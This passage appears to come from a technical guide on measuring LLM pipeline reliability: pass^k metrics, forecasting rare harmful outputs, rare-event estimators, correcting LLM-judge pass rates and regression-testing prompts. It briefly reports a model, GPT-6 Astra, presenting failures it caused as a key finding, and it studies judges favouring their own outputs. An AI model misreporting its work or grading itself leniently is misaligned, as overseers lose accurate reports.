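| A user who tries again | Usually gets a good output | Gets another failure |
| A developer who investigates a complaint | Usually can't reproduce it | Can reproduce it at once |

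A test that runs 300 different emails once each can't distinguish these products, since it will find about 15 failures in either. The developer has to run some of the emails again to tell them apart. The second product is usually easier to fix, because the failing emails may have something in common that the prompt can address. It is also less fair, because it fails the same customers every time, perhaps those who write in dialect or forward long threads.

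Researchers use two measures with confusingly similar names. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) defines pass@k as the probability of at least one success in *k* tries at the same task, and pass^k as the probability that all *k* tries succeed. On τ-bench, the benchmark that introduced pass^k, GPT-4o succeeded on 61% of retail tasks in one try but on only 25% in all eight of eight tries. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which reports these figures, labels the 25% figure "pass@8", although it is pass^8, so readers have to check which measure a paper means.

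A model's measured reliability depends on whether the test counts success on a single try, at least once in several tries, or every time. In Li and colleagues' tests, the small open model Qwen3.8-27B succeeded in 51.7% of single tries. It completed 89.35% of the tasks at least once in 20 tries, but only 10.93% in all 20. A developer who saw only the 89.35% figure would think the model could do almost every task. Claude Opus 5 completed 47.53% of the tasks in all 20 tries and Kimi-K3 completed 17.60%, although their single-try success rates were only nine percentage points apart. Many failed attempts also ended normally after valid changes to the database, so a log of completed calls would not have revealed the failures.

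The failures are also spread unevenly across tasks. If Claude Opus 5 had the same 66.5% chance of success on every task, it would succeed on all 20 tries at a task only 0.03% of the time (0.665^20). It did so on nearly half of the tasks, so it must handle many tasks almost perfectly and fail often on the others.

*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) found a more even split in a different set of agent tasks. Agents passed 19.3% of single runs but 13.8% of five-run sequences. Of the 24 tasks that agents passed at least once, they passed 12 every time, and a single run could not have identified those 12.

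Better models may improve consistency more than they expand the range of problems that can be solved. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (2026) ran two models, Luna and the stronger Sol, three times each on cases that involved diagnosing a fault in a computer system. The share of cases solved at least once was only 2 to 7 percentage points higher with Sol than with Luna, but the share solved in some runs and missed in others fell from 32–36% to 7–8%. On Luna, one method scored 62%, 69% and 76% in its three runs, while a competing method scored between 66% and 71%, so a developer who ran each method once could have picked either as the better one.

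The support tool reads each email once, so its makers mainly need the ordinary failure rate. Pass^k matters more when many people need the same answer. If 20 students ask the Warsaw chatbot when the session ends, pass^20 is the chance that all of them get the right date.

### Forecasting failures that have not happened yet

All the limits so far treat a test as a pass or fail. But one email that passes may have had a 1 in 50 chance of failing, and another may have had no realistic chance. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use these hidden differences to forecast failures at a scale much larger than the test.

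The *elicitation probability* of an input is the probability that a fresh output for that input shows the behaviour in question. One way to estimate it is to run the input many times and count how often the behaviour appears. If 3 of 100 summaries of an email misstate the request, the email's elicitation probability is about 0.03. The highest elicitation probability among a product's inputs tends to rise with the number of inputs, because a larger set is more likely to include extreme ones.

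The forecast then has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability *p* into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), where log is the natural logarithm. The score rises with *p*.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of inputs, S(ψ), that score above each value: log S(ψ) = aψ + b. The slope *a* is negative, because fewer inputs reach higher scores.
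3. To forecast the threshold that only 1 input in *n* exceeds, set S(ψ) to 1/n. The line gives ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and p = exp(−exp(−ψ)) turns the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that engineers use to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in a large sample follow one of three distributions. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail produces this line.

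Suppose that 1 email in 100 has an elicitation probability p of at least 0.001, and 1 in 1,000 has at least 0.01. From the first threshold to the second, −log p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the straight line continues, −log p falls by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of emails. The threshold is then about 0.05 for 1 email in 10,000 and about 0.26 for 1 in a million. A test of 1,000 emails might produce no failures, yet the riskiest of a million emails would fail about one time in four.

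The researchers also forecast the probability of at least one failure in *n* runs, which is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). This can be high even if each input is very unlikely to fail. A million inputs that each fail one time in a million have a 63% chance of producing at least one failure. The average failure rate is what matters for a support tool, where one bad summary is tolerable, but one failure could be too many for a model that might explain how to make a poison gas.

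Most of the experiments concerned requests of that kind. The researchers generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous substances and tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, or 86% when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000. The average miss was 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. Forecasts were too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fits a curve to all the scores instead of the highest ten, were too low 72% of the time.

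These experiments mostly calculated the probability of one specific answer directly from the model's token probabilities, which takes little compute but requires access to those probabilities. In a smaller test, the researchers instead sampled 100 or more outputs per query from Claude 3.5 Haiku, as a developer could through an API. Their forecasts of the highest probability were off by 17 percentage points on average.

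For the support tool, running 1,000 emails 100 times each would mean generating and grading 100,000 summaries. The method also needs about ten inputs that fail at least occasionally, so it can't produce a forecast if nothing fails in the test. The models in the study are old, and the straight line is a pattern the researchers observed in their data, so a developer would have to check that it still holds.

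The most important assumption is that test inputs and real inputs come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when the distributions differ. They note that earlier use or a small beta test can supply suitable test inputs, but that adversaries may change their queries in response to the model and ordinary users may find new uses for it.

### Newer ways to measure rare failures

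Several methods from 2026 are designed to measure the rate of a rare failure with fewer runs. They all make the failure more common in the test, then correct the measured rate to account for this.

In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) estimated low failure rates with fewer tests by choosing the inputs. They varied the names and numbers in templates for school mathematics problems to get about 100,000 versions of each. Failures clustered on a few values. In one template, 81% of the failures by Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite came from versions where a certain area was 35, because the model kept getting 35 × 43 wrong. The researchers first sampled at random, noted which values appeared in the failures, and sampled those values more often in later rounds. To correct for this, if a value came up ten times as often as it would at random, they counted each failure with that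 value as a tenth of a failure.

On this template, the method needed 156 times fewer runs than random sampling for an equally precise estimate when the model answered each problem 16 times and a majority vote decided the result. Voting over that many answers removes chance errors and leaves the systematic ones. With a vote among four answers, the saving nearly disappeared (1.06 times fewer runs). Most products use the first answer, so their developers should expect a gain closer to 1.06 unless the failures are very regular.

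The support tool's makers could still borrow the idea by writing email templates, varying the product, request and length, and concentrating their tests on the combinations that fail. They would know the right answer for each version because they wrote it. But they would be measuring the failure rate on templates. To estimate the rate for customers, they would also need to know how often each combination arrives in real email.

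Other methods keep the input fixed and look for rare outputs. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, generate many responses to one prompt in parallel, pausing at intervals. At each pause, they group the partial responses by how likely they seem to end in the failure, copy those in sparse groups and drop some from crowded ones. Each original's weight is split among its copies, so the final weighted count is unbiased, meaning its average over many repeats equals the true rate.

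They tried this on a tiny story-writing model that produced a toxic continuation of one opening about 1.24 times in 100,000. With a budget of 14,336 samples, one of the best versions gave an average estimate of 1.25 in 100,000 over 40 repeats. But the estimates had a standard deviation of 2.07 in 100,000, which is larger than the rate, so a developer who ran the method once could easily get a misleading answer. This version was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. The best versions group the responses using the model's hidden states, the intermediate numbers it calculates while writing. A version that scores only the visible text did worse than ordinary sampling on this task, though it did better on a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B.

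*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) addresses a common problem in safety work. A company trains a model to stop doing something, tests it 2,000 times before and after, and sees no failures in either round. The company can't tell whether the training helped, because a failure rate too low to show up in 2,000 tests could still have changed.

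The researchers undo the training and keep going in the same direction. For each possible next fragment of text, they subtract its log-probability after training from its log-probability before, and add a multiple, α, of that difference to the earlier model. Setting α to −1 gives the trained model and 0 gives the earlier one, while positive values give models that fail increasingly often. The researchers measure the failure rate at one high value of α, estimate how steeply its logarithm changes there, and extend a straight line back to −1 to estimate the trained model's failure rate. In their main example, the failure is writing code that compares two secret passwords in an unsafe way. At α = 4.5, the model failed in 124 of 1,024 runs. Measuring the original rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

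In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the directly measured rate, for rates down to about 1 in 100,000. All the cases involved short pieces of code from one model, Qwen3-8B. One of the four misses was an underestimate, the more dangerous kind of error, at only about an eighth of the measured rate.

The usual ways of scoring estimates of rare-event probabilities handle errors badly. Some treat a twofold underestimate and a twofold overestimate as equally bad, and some give an infinite penalty to an estimate of zero, which makes an average impossible. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) propose a score that stays finite at zero and lets the user decide how much more to penalize underestimates. They also propose GA-AMLS, an estimator that searches a model's internal activations for states that produce a chosen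 fragment of text. It generally matched or beat older methods when both kinds of error were penalized about equally. When underestimates were penalized much more, an older method scored better because it tends to overestimate.

Calculating the score requires the true rate, so researchers can use it to compare methods in a laboratory, but a developer can't use it to find out how wrong a particular estimate is. Parulekar and Liu used reference rates from about 4.3 billion random inputs per distribution. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would occur only about four times in that many inputs. They tested models with one to four layers, far smaller than any commercial model, and state that their estimates are not safety guarantees.

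| Method | What it estimates | What it needs | Usable with only an API? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues: extreme-value forecast | The risk from the worst of many inputs | Realistic inputs and many runs of each | Yes, at a high cost |
| Kim and colleagues: sampling where failures cluster | The failure rate across versions of a template | Templates, known answers and clustered failures | Yes |
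| Liu and colleagues: weighted ensemble | The failure rate for one fixed prompt | A score for half-written outputs; hidden states for the best versions | Only the weaker version, and only if the API can continue a half-written output |
| Reichherzer and colleagues: ALE | Failure rates before and after training | Both models and their full token probabilities | No |
| Parulekar and Liu: GA-AMLS | How often random inputs produce a chosen fragment | Internal activations | No |

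The last three are mainly useful to model providers and to people who run open models. Even with full access, the support tool's makers would get a failure rate for one email at a time from the weighted ensemble, but they want the rate across all customer emails. A random sample of real emails is still the most dependable way to estimate that rate, and the sample's size limits how rare a failure they can rule out.

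### Errors that more tests can't reduce

All these calculations assume that the test inputs resemble the real ones. Suppose 2% of customers forward a long thread and the tool misreads half of those threads, so at least 1% of its summaries are wrong. If the makers wrote their own test emails and never thought of threads, they could run a million tests without finding an error and calculate an upper limit of 3 in a million on the error rate. A random sample of 300 real emails would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. But it would contain only about six threads, so a separate claim about threads would require testing a few hundred of them.

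These estimates also assume that the grader is right. If the grader misses half of the bad summaries, 300 clean results allow a true failure rate of up to about 2% instead of 1%. If it never recognises a certain kind of failure, clean results put no limit on how often that kind occurs. False alarms matter too, especially when failures are rare. If a tool fails 1 time in 100,000, a grader that wrongly rejects 1 good summary in 100 would report about 3,000 failures in 300,000 tests, of which only about three would be real. People can check some of the grades to measure these errors and partly correct for them, but running more tests with the same grader makes the estimate more precise without correcting the errors.

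Finally, a test result applies to the system as it was during the test. Suppose a developer using Sonnet 4 had finished 300,000 clean tests on August 4, 2025, and had ruled out a failure rate above 1 in 100,000. The next day, Anthropic's routing bug began sending about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. If those servers spoiled 1 in 100 of their replies, the failure rate would have risen to at least 8 in 100,000, and the developer could have learned of it only from measurements after release.

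## Can a language model grade outputs that no person reads?

People can't realistically grade all 40,000 of the support tool's monthly summaries, but a model judge can do it cheaply. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports spending $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimates that human graders would have cost $5,000 to $7,500. A firm whose staff aren't allowed to read customers' emails may still be allowed to pass them to a second model.

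But a judge makes mistakes, so the share of outputs it passes isn't the share that are good. Epidemiologists have the same problem when they estimate how common a disease is from an unreliable test, and the usual correction for model judges comes from epidemiology.

### How to build a judge

A judge is a second prompt. For the support tool, it would contain the customer's email, the summary and a guide for scoring one criterion, such as whether the summary states what the customer asks for. Under that guide, a summary might pass if an agent who read only the summary would know what the customer wants, and fail if the request is missing or wrong. The guide should also cover awkward cases, such as an email with two requests.

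The judge writes a short rationale and then a verdict, and code stores both. If the judge cites a missing order number when it rejects an output, the makers can see that the guide needs tightening, as Apple's presenters did with their book tags. But the rationale is only model-generated text, so a sensible one doesn't prove that the verdict is right.

The judge needs the same material a human grader would need. Without the email, it could assess only whether a summary sounds plausible, and the support tool's worst summaries do sound plausible. The judge should also run as a separate call, because a model may grade its own summary more leniently in the conversation where it wrote it.

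Some judges compare two outputs and pick the better one. Yang and colleagues note that such judges can favour the answer in a particular position, and that judges also tend to favour longer answers. Running each comparison in both orders exposes the position bias. A prompt author who wants a failure rate usually needs a pass-or-fail verdict on each output rather than a comparison.

### Correcting the pass rate

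A pass-or-fail judge's sensitivity is the share of good outputs that it passes, and its specificity is the share of bad outputs that it fails. People estimate both by comparing the judge's grades with their own on a set of outputs called the calibration set. If the judge passes 98 of 100 good summaries and fails 30 of 50 bad ones, its estimated sensitivity is 0.98 and its estimated specificity is 0.60.

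Youden's J combines the two:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that passes good and bad outputs at the same rate has a J of 0, and its verdicts contain no information about quality. The judge in the example has a J of 0.58.

Let θ (theta) be the true share of good outputs. The judge passes most of the good ones and, by mistake, some of the bad ones:

raw pass rate = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity)

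Solving this for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which its inventors published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

θ = (raw pass rate + specificity − 1) / J

Suppose the judge passes 92% of the support tool's summaries. The corrected pass rate is (0.92 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.58, or about 90%, so about 10% of the summaries are bad, rather than the 8% that the judge rejected. For 1,000 summaries, the numbers look like this:

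| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good summaries | 879 | 18 | 897 |
| Bad summaries | 41 | 62 | 103 |
| Total | 920 | 80 | 1,000 |

The raw rate understated failures here because the judge passed 41 bad summaries and rejected only 18 good ones. If failures were rare enough, the raw rate would overstate them. If the tool met its makers' target of 1 bad summary in 200, for example, the same judge would reject about 2.3% of summaries, nearly all of them good, and the makers might spend weeks looking for faults that didn't exist. With this judge, the raw rate is right only when the true failure rate is about 4.8%.

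J also determines how much the judge's rejection rate moves when the true failure rate changes. If the true failure rate doubled from 0.5% to 1%, the rejection rate would rise by 0.58 times that half-point increase, from about 2.3% to 2.6%, which the makers could easily overlook.

### How certain is the corrected rate?

The correction is uncertain because the makers estimate the judge's error rates from a small sample. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for sampling error in both the test set and the calibration set. With 40,000 judged summaries and the 150 calibration summaries above, the formula gives a 95% interval for the failure rate of about 3% to 15%. Having the judge grade more summaries would hardly narrow the interval, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the calibration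 set.

In the researchers' simulations, the judge had a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, and each run used 1,000 test outputs and 200 calibration outputs. Intervals around the raw pass rate almost never contained the true pass rate, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error cancelled out. The corrected intervals contained it about 95% of the time. They were equally reliable on real votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

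If people have to grade outputs anyway, the makers could skip the judge and use the human grades directly, which is often better. At a failure rate of 10%, they would need to read about 500 random summaries to find 50 bad ones, and those 500 grades alone would give an interval of roughly 7% to 13% for the failure rate.

Lee and colleagues work out when a corrected judge is more precise than the same number of human grades. In the most favourable case, where half of the outputs are good, a judge that is equally accurate on good and bad outputs has to be right about 85% of the time. By the same formula, if 1 in 200 outputs fails, the judge has to be right more than 99.5% of the time, so it must make mistakes less often than the product does. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough to beat human grading, though Claude Opus 4.6 came fairly close. On AlpacaEval,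 another benchmark, the older and smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

A language-model judge may save no human work when it is used for a single measurement of a rare failure. It becomes more useful when the makers can apply one round of human grading to many later measurements, or when people can't read the later outputs.

### Prediction-powered inference

Another method starts from the human grades and uses the judge to make them more precise. It is called prediction-powered inference, and PPI++ is a refined version. People grade a random sample of outputs, and the judge grades that sample and a much larger set. The estimate is:

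θ = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on the large set − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Suppose people pass 88% of 300 summaries. The judge passes 90% of the same 300 but 92% of all 40,000, which suggests that the sample contained a slightly higher share of bad summaries than the full set. PPI++ therefore raises the human figure by the 2-point difference multiplied by a weight, λ, which depends on how closely the judge's verdicts follow the human ones. For this judge, λ would be about 0.73, which gives 0.88 + 0.73 × 0.02, or about 89.5%.

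If the judge is useless, λ in PPI++ falls to about zero and the estimate is the human pass rate. Rogan–Gladen divides by J, so its estimate varies widely when the judge is poor. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, reports that *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) also found PPI++ more precise than Rogan–Gladen in simulations, especially with weak judges.

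How much PPI++ improves on human grading alone depends on how common failures are. With the judge above and a 10% failure rate, PPI++ with 300 human grades is about as precise as 520 human grades alone. At a 0.5% failure rate, it is only as precise as about 325, because most of the judge's rejections are then false alarms.

The two methods also assume that different things stay the same. PPI++ needs human grades for a representative sample of the outputs it is used to measure. Lee and colleagues show that the original form of prediction-powered inference gives a biased estimate if the failure rate has changed since people graded the sample. Rogan–Gladen still works after such a change, as long as the judge passes the same share of good outputs and catches the same share of bad ones as before. PPI++ is therefore safer for a firm that can grade a fresh sample each time, while a firm that can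 grade only once has to use Rogan–Gladen and hope that the judge's error rates hold.

### When one calibration set is reused

The judge's error rates may not hold if the pipeline starts making different mistakes. Suppose the makers of the support tool switch to a new model, and the true failure rate rises from 10% to 12%. The new model's bad summaries are better written, so the judge catches 40% of them instead of 60%. If the makers correct the new pass rate with the old calibration set, they will estimate a failure rate of about 8% and conclude that the new model is better.

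Fiedler found a real comparison that went wrong in this way. He compared the accuracy of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Gemma 3 was really 4.8 percentage points more accurate. Two other models acted as judges, and Fiedler tried several ways of correcting their verdicts:

| Estimate of Gemma 3's lead, in percentage points | Judge: Mistral Large | Judge: Gemma 4 31B |
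|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −11.5 |
| Rogan–Gladen, one calibration set for both models | −33.0 | −21.8 |
| Rogan–Gladen, a calibration set for each model | −0.2 | −6.6 |
| PPI++, a calibration set for each model | +14.9 | +13.7 |

With a shared calibration set, the correction increased the raw error, and the 95% intervals (−49.3 to −19.4 for Mistral Large) clearly excluded the true value. With separate sets, Rogan–Gladen gave intervals about 100 points wide, which made them almost uninformative. PPI++ got the direction right but greatly overstated the lead.

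The judges were poor at this task. Mistral Large had a J of 0.09 on Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's. Any mismatch between the calibration set and the outputs gets divided by J, so a small J turns a modest mismatch into a large error. Fiedler recommends that evaluators report each model's J and the difference between them. A clear difference is a strong sign that the models should not share a calibration set.

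Shared calibration can mislead even when J does not clearly differ between models. On mathematics questions, J was between 0.40 and 0.67, and the differences between the two models were small enough to be chance. Gemma 3 actually led by 0.3 points, but shared calibration put it behind by 8.9 points with one judge and 5.7 with the other, and both intervals excluded zero. The PPI++ intervals included the true lead.

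Fiedler's results show that a prompt author who changes the model needs human grades for some of the new outputs. He tested two small, fairly old models on one benchmark, which is too little evidence to estimate how often reversals happen.

A corrected rate can also be impossible. If the judge in the example passed 99% of summaries, more than the 98% of good summaries it supposedly passes, the formula would give a pass rate of about 102%. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), a study of model judges, the correction pushed 30 of 35 scores above 100%, although the judges' ranking stayed roughly the same. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) tested whether models recommend items that don't exist in a catalogue. For films, people had labelled only three such items, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. The makers could cap such a figure at 0% or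 100%, but they should treat it as a sign that the calibration set is too small or doesn't match the outputs.

### How good are current judges?

Language-model judges do well when the material they are given contains the answer. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a judge decide whether two comments on a scientific paper were similar. It recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a Youden's J of about 0.84. The study then ran the judge on 65,704 pairs and applied the Rogan–Gladen correction. The calibration set had no pairs of two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the judge was equally accurate on those.

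*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* also gave its judge the narrow task of matching each recommended title to a catalogue entry. The judge made 8 errors in one direction and 16 in the other, which partly cancelled, so its overall rate was off by only 4 percentage points. But on Yelp items, a simple rule that compares the words in two titles did slightly better than the judge, which is a reason to try code first.

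Judges do much worse when a criterion calls for expert taste. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked models to choose the better AI safety research proposal in each of 92 pairs. The best model in August, Claude Fable 5, agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Another researcher would agree with them an estimated 77% of the time. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of agents. With 92 pairs, each score is uncertain by about 10 points either way, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

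The experts found this hard too, and no judge can reliably match human preferences that people don't share. Before discussing the proposals, the experts agreed an estimated 53% of the time. Baig and colleagues had them talk through their disagreements and kept only the preferences they held strongly, which raised agreement to 68%. It reached 77% after the researchers also dropped pairs with similar scores.

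There is evidence that models can assess complex work well. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found that AI reviews of journal articles beat reviews by well-paid experts on every measure they could construct. Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, reports that former journal editors preferred the AI reviews in the large majority of cases, as did an AI judge. But a review can be useful to an author even if one of its six points is wrong, whereas a grader has to reach the right verdict, however persuasive its rationale.

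The same divide appears when models do the work themselves. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks from their own research group, Epoch AI. The models did better on clearly defined tasks, such as coding, than on tasks that needed judgement. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then reported these failures as a key finding.

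For the support tool, a judge should therefore be fairly good at deciding whether a summary states the customer's request. It would probably do worse on urgency unless the scoring guide explains what counts as urgent, and even worse at deciding whether a summary is "helpful". The makers can split "helpful" into narrower questions and measure the judge's errors on each.

### Do models prefer their own work?

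A judge may also overrate text that it, or a similar model, wrote, a bias researchers call self-preference. Yang and colleagues found pronounced self-preference in several leading models that were otherwise good at telling strong answers from weak ones. This should worry a prompt author, because such a judge can do well in general tests and still overrate the output of the pipeline it is meant to check.

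A strong model may choose its own answer because that answer is better, which makes self-preference hard to measure. Yang and colleagues tried to separate self-preference from answer quality. They had 20 models answer the same 100 questions, and had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score every answer out of 10. They treated two answers as equally good if their scores were within 0.25 of each other. They counted how often each model chose its own answer over an equally good one, and subtracted a baseline to account for the model's general style preferences.

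More capable models did not have less self-preference, and some had more. Self-preference fell by 31.5% on average when the judge compared answers on separate qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, instead of making one overall choice. Models also decided which answers were equally good, which weakens these findings. When three experts grouped the hardest cases by quality, they agreed with the automatic classification 79.8% of the time, so some of the supposedly equal pairs were probably unequal.

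Self-preference may matter less on narrower tasks. The judge in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* came from the same company as one of the four models it graded, but was no more lenient towards that model. It wasn't shown which model had produced each film title, and a title has little style to recognise.

Using a judge from a different provider is an easy precaution, but it doesn't replace measuring the judge's errors. If the judge is lenient towards the pipeline's own model, it will have low specificity on that model's outputs, and the calibration set will show this if it contains enough of them.

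### Who checks the judge?

If a pipeline's makers can't trust one model's summaries without checking them, it seems odd to trust another model's verdicts on those summaries. They could add a second judge to check the first, but that judge would need checking too. Even if the judges agree, they may be wrong, since two models can miss the same errors.

A human-graded sample stops the regress. Lee and colleagues define the true pass rate as the share of outputs that people would judge correct, so human grades are the standard that the judge is supposed to match. The makers measure how often the judge departs from that standard and correct for it, so they don't have to believe that the judge is good. A bad judge then produces a wide interval instead of a false sense of precision. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* answers the objection on similar grounds, since its judge is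 anchored to human labels and the paper reports the error that remains.

This works only if people grade carefully and independently of the judge. The labelling form in that study displayed the judge's verdict, which the paper acknowledges may have made people more likely to agree with it. Graders should see only the email and the summary. Two people should grade some of the same summaries. If they often disagree, the criterion needs more work before anyone calibrates a judge against it.

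The makers have to grade some summaries that the judge passed as well as some that it rejected. If they look for bad summaries only among the rejected ones, they will find only those the judge caught, and its specificity will appear to be 100%. If they take more summaries from one group than the other, they have to weight the results accordingly. They should also avoid using the calibration set to adjust the judge's prompt, for the same reason that they need fresh emails after fixing the summariser.

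Human grades also become outdated. A new model, a new kind of customer or an update to the judge can change the judge's error rates, and the makers would need to grade another sample to check whether they had changed.

### When the author may read nothing

A prompt author who isn't allowed to read any outputs can't grade a sample of them. No calculation can fully replace that grading, but several things can help.

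The shops that use the support tool may be allowed to read the outputs, since they already read their own customers' emails. Each shop could grade 200 summaries on its own system and send back four counts: good summaries that the judge passed, good ones it rejected, bad ones it passed and bad ones it rejected. The makers could then calculate the judge's sensitivity and specificity without any email leaving the shop. The graders would need the makers' scoring guide and some practice with it, so that different shops apply the same standard.

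If nobody will do this, the author can calibrate the judge on outputs that people may read, such as summaries of emails from volunteers, and apply the error rates to the private ones. The Rogan–Gladen correction works even if the two groups have different failure rates, but it assumes that the judge is as accurate on private emails as on volunteered ones. An author who can't read the private emails has no direct way to check that assumption. Fiedler's biology comparison shows how badly this can go wrong.

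Planted errors are another source of evidence. Code can take summaries known to be good, change "refund" to "exchange", and count how many of the altered summaries the judge catches. The share it catches is its specificity for that kind of error, and no one has to grade the altered summaries. This figure probably overstates how well the judge catches natural errors, which tend to be subtler, but a judge that misses planted errors isn't ready for use.

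The author should also report a range of failure rates based on how accurate the judge might plausibly be. If the judge passes 92% of private summaries and has a sensitivity of 0.98, a specificity of 0.80 would imply a failure rate of about 8%, while a specificity of 0.40 would imply about 16%. An author who can't narrow that range can claim only that the failure rate probably lies within it. The author can still run the judge on live outputs and report its pass rate, but a change in that rate could come from the summaries, the customers or the judge.

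If an app runs on the phone and reports nothing back, the prompt author sees neither the outputs nor a judge model's verdicts on them, so the author can use the judge only on test inputs.

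## How is a changed prompt or model tested before everyone receives it?

A measured failure rate applies to one version of a pipeline, and most pipelines keep changing. Suppose support agents complain that the tool describes requests vaguely, with phrases like "unhappy about the coat". The makers add a line to the prompt: "Always state the request as a single action, such as refund or exchange." The new line could make the model leave out a request when a customer asks for two things, or invent one when a customer only wants to report a problem, as the one with the smoking battery may.

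The makers should start by recording the change, because a team that doesn't know what it changed will struggle to undo it. *Promptware Engineering* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) cites a study of real projects whose developers had documented only 21.9% of their prompt changes. Two members of Anthropic's Claude Code team told Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, that a designated owner must approve every edit to the product's system prompt.

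### The regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed set of cases that a team reruns after a change to find anything that has stopped working. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends building it from the product's core tasks and its past failures. The team reruns it whenever the model, the prompt template, the retrieval ranking or much of the document collection changes. The graders look for broken rules rather than different wording, so a rephrased but accurate summary still passes.

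Anthropic's *Continuous evals in CI* adds that a test suite needs upkeep. As models improve, they pass some cases every time, so the team has to add harder ones found through monitoring. The comparison between the old and new prompts stays valid as long as both run on the same cases.

Suppose the makers run both prompts on 500 emails:

| | New prompt passes | New prompt fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
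| Old prompt passes | 435 | 15 | 450 |
| Old prompt fails | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Total | 455 | 45 | 500 |

The pass rate rises from 90% to 91%. The makers can check whether this could be chance with McNemar's exact test, which leaves out the 465 emails that had the same result under both prompts. If the prompts were equally good, each of the other 35 would be as likely to be a fix as a break. A split at least as uneven as 20 fixes to 15 breaks would then happen about half the time (p ≈ 0.5), so this result is not good evidence that the new prompt is better. To meet the usual 5% threshold, the split would have to be at least 24 to 11.

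Testing both prompts on the same emails is called a paired comparison. It is more precise than testing each prompt on a separate set, because neither prompt can get easier emails. Here the standard error of the difference is about 1.2 percentage points, compared with about 1.9 for two separate sets of 500 emails.

The overall gain is indistinguishable from chance, but the new prompt fails on 15 emails that the old one handled correctly. Researchers call these negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no universal signal that predicts them when a new model replaces an old one, so teams have to run the cases to find them. *AgentDevel* (2026) bases the decision to promote or discard a new version on flips in both directions.

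Some of the 15 may be chance variation between runs. The makers can estimate how many by running the old prompt twice and counting the emails whose results change. They can also rerun the 35 changed emails several times under both prompts. Rerunning only the new prompt would bias the comparison against it, since the old prompt may have passed some of those emails by luck.

*CASPER* (2026), following an earlier case study of toxicity detection, recommends tracking regressions in groups of related cases, called slices, because a single failed case is too small a unit to judge by and the overall average is too broad. Suppose that 9 of the 15 broken emails contain no request, and that no such email improved. This 9-to-0 split has a p-value of about 0.004, which is strong evidence if the makers defined the group beforehand. If they found the group by searching through dozens, they should confirm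 the result on new emails.

The word "always" is probably the cause. Cat Wu of the Claude Code team told Willison that prompt authors should look for exceptions to each instruction. Her team had found several instructions in its own system prompt that were right about 90% of the time.

### Removing and adding lines

A team can find out what each line of a prompt does by removing one line at a time and rerunning the test suite, a method called ablation. Anthropic used this method to find that the word limit in Claude Code's system prompt was harmful.

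Ablation can also reveal old lines that no longer help. The Claude Code team has cut its system prompt by 80% for its newest models, partly because examples and prohibitions that helped earlier models were limiting the new ones. According to OpenAI's advice for GPT-5.6, which Willison also quotes, leaner system prompts raised scores by roughly 10–15% in a sample of internal coding tests and cut the number of tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) by 41–66%.

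Testing a 40-line prompt by removing one line at a time takes 20,000 runs on a suite of 500 cases. With 40 comparisons at the 5% threshold, about two lines that have no effect will seem to matter by chance. And if two lines ask for the same thing, removing either one may change nothing, even though the prompt needs one of them.

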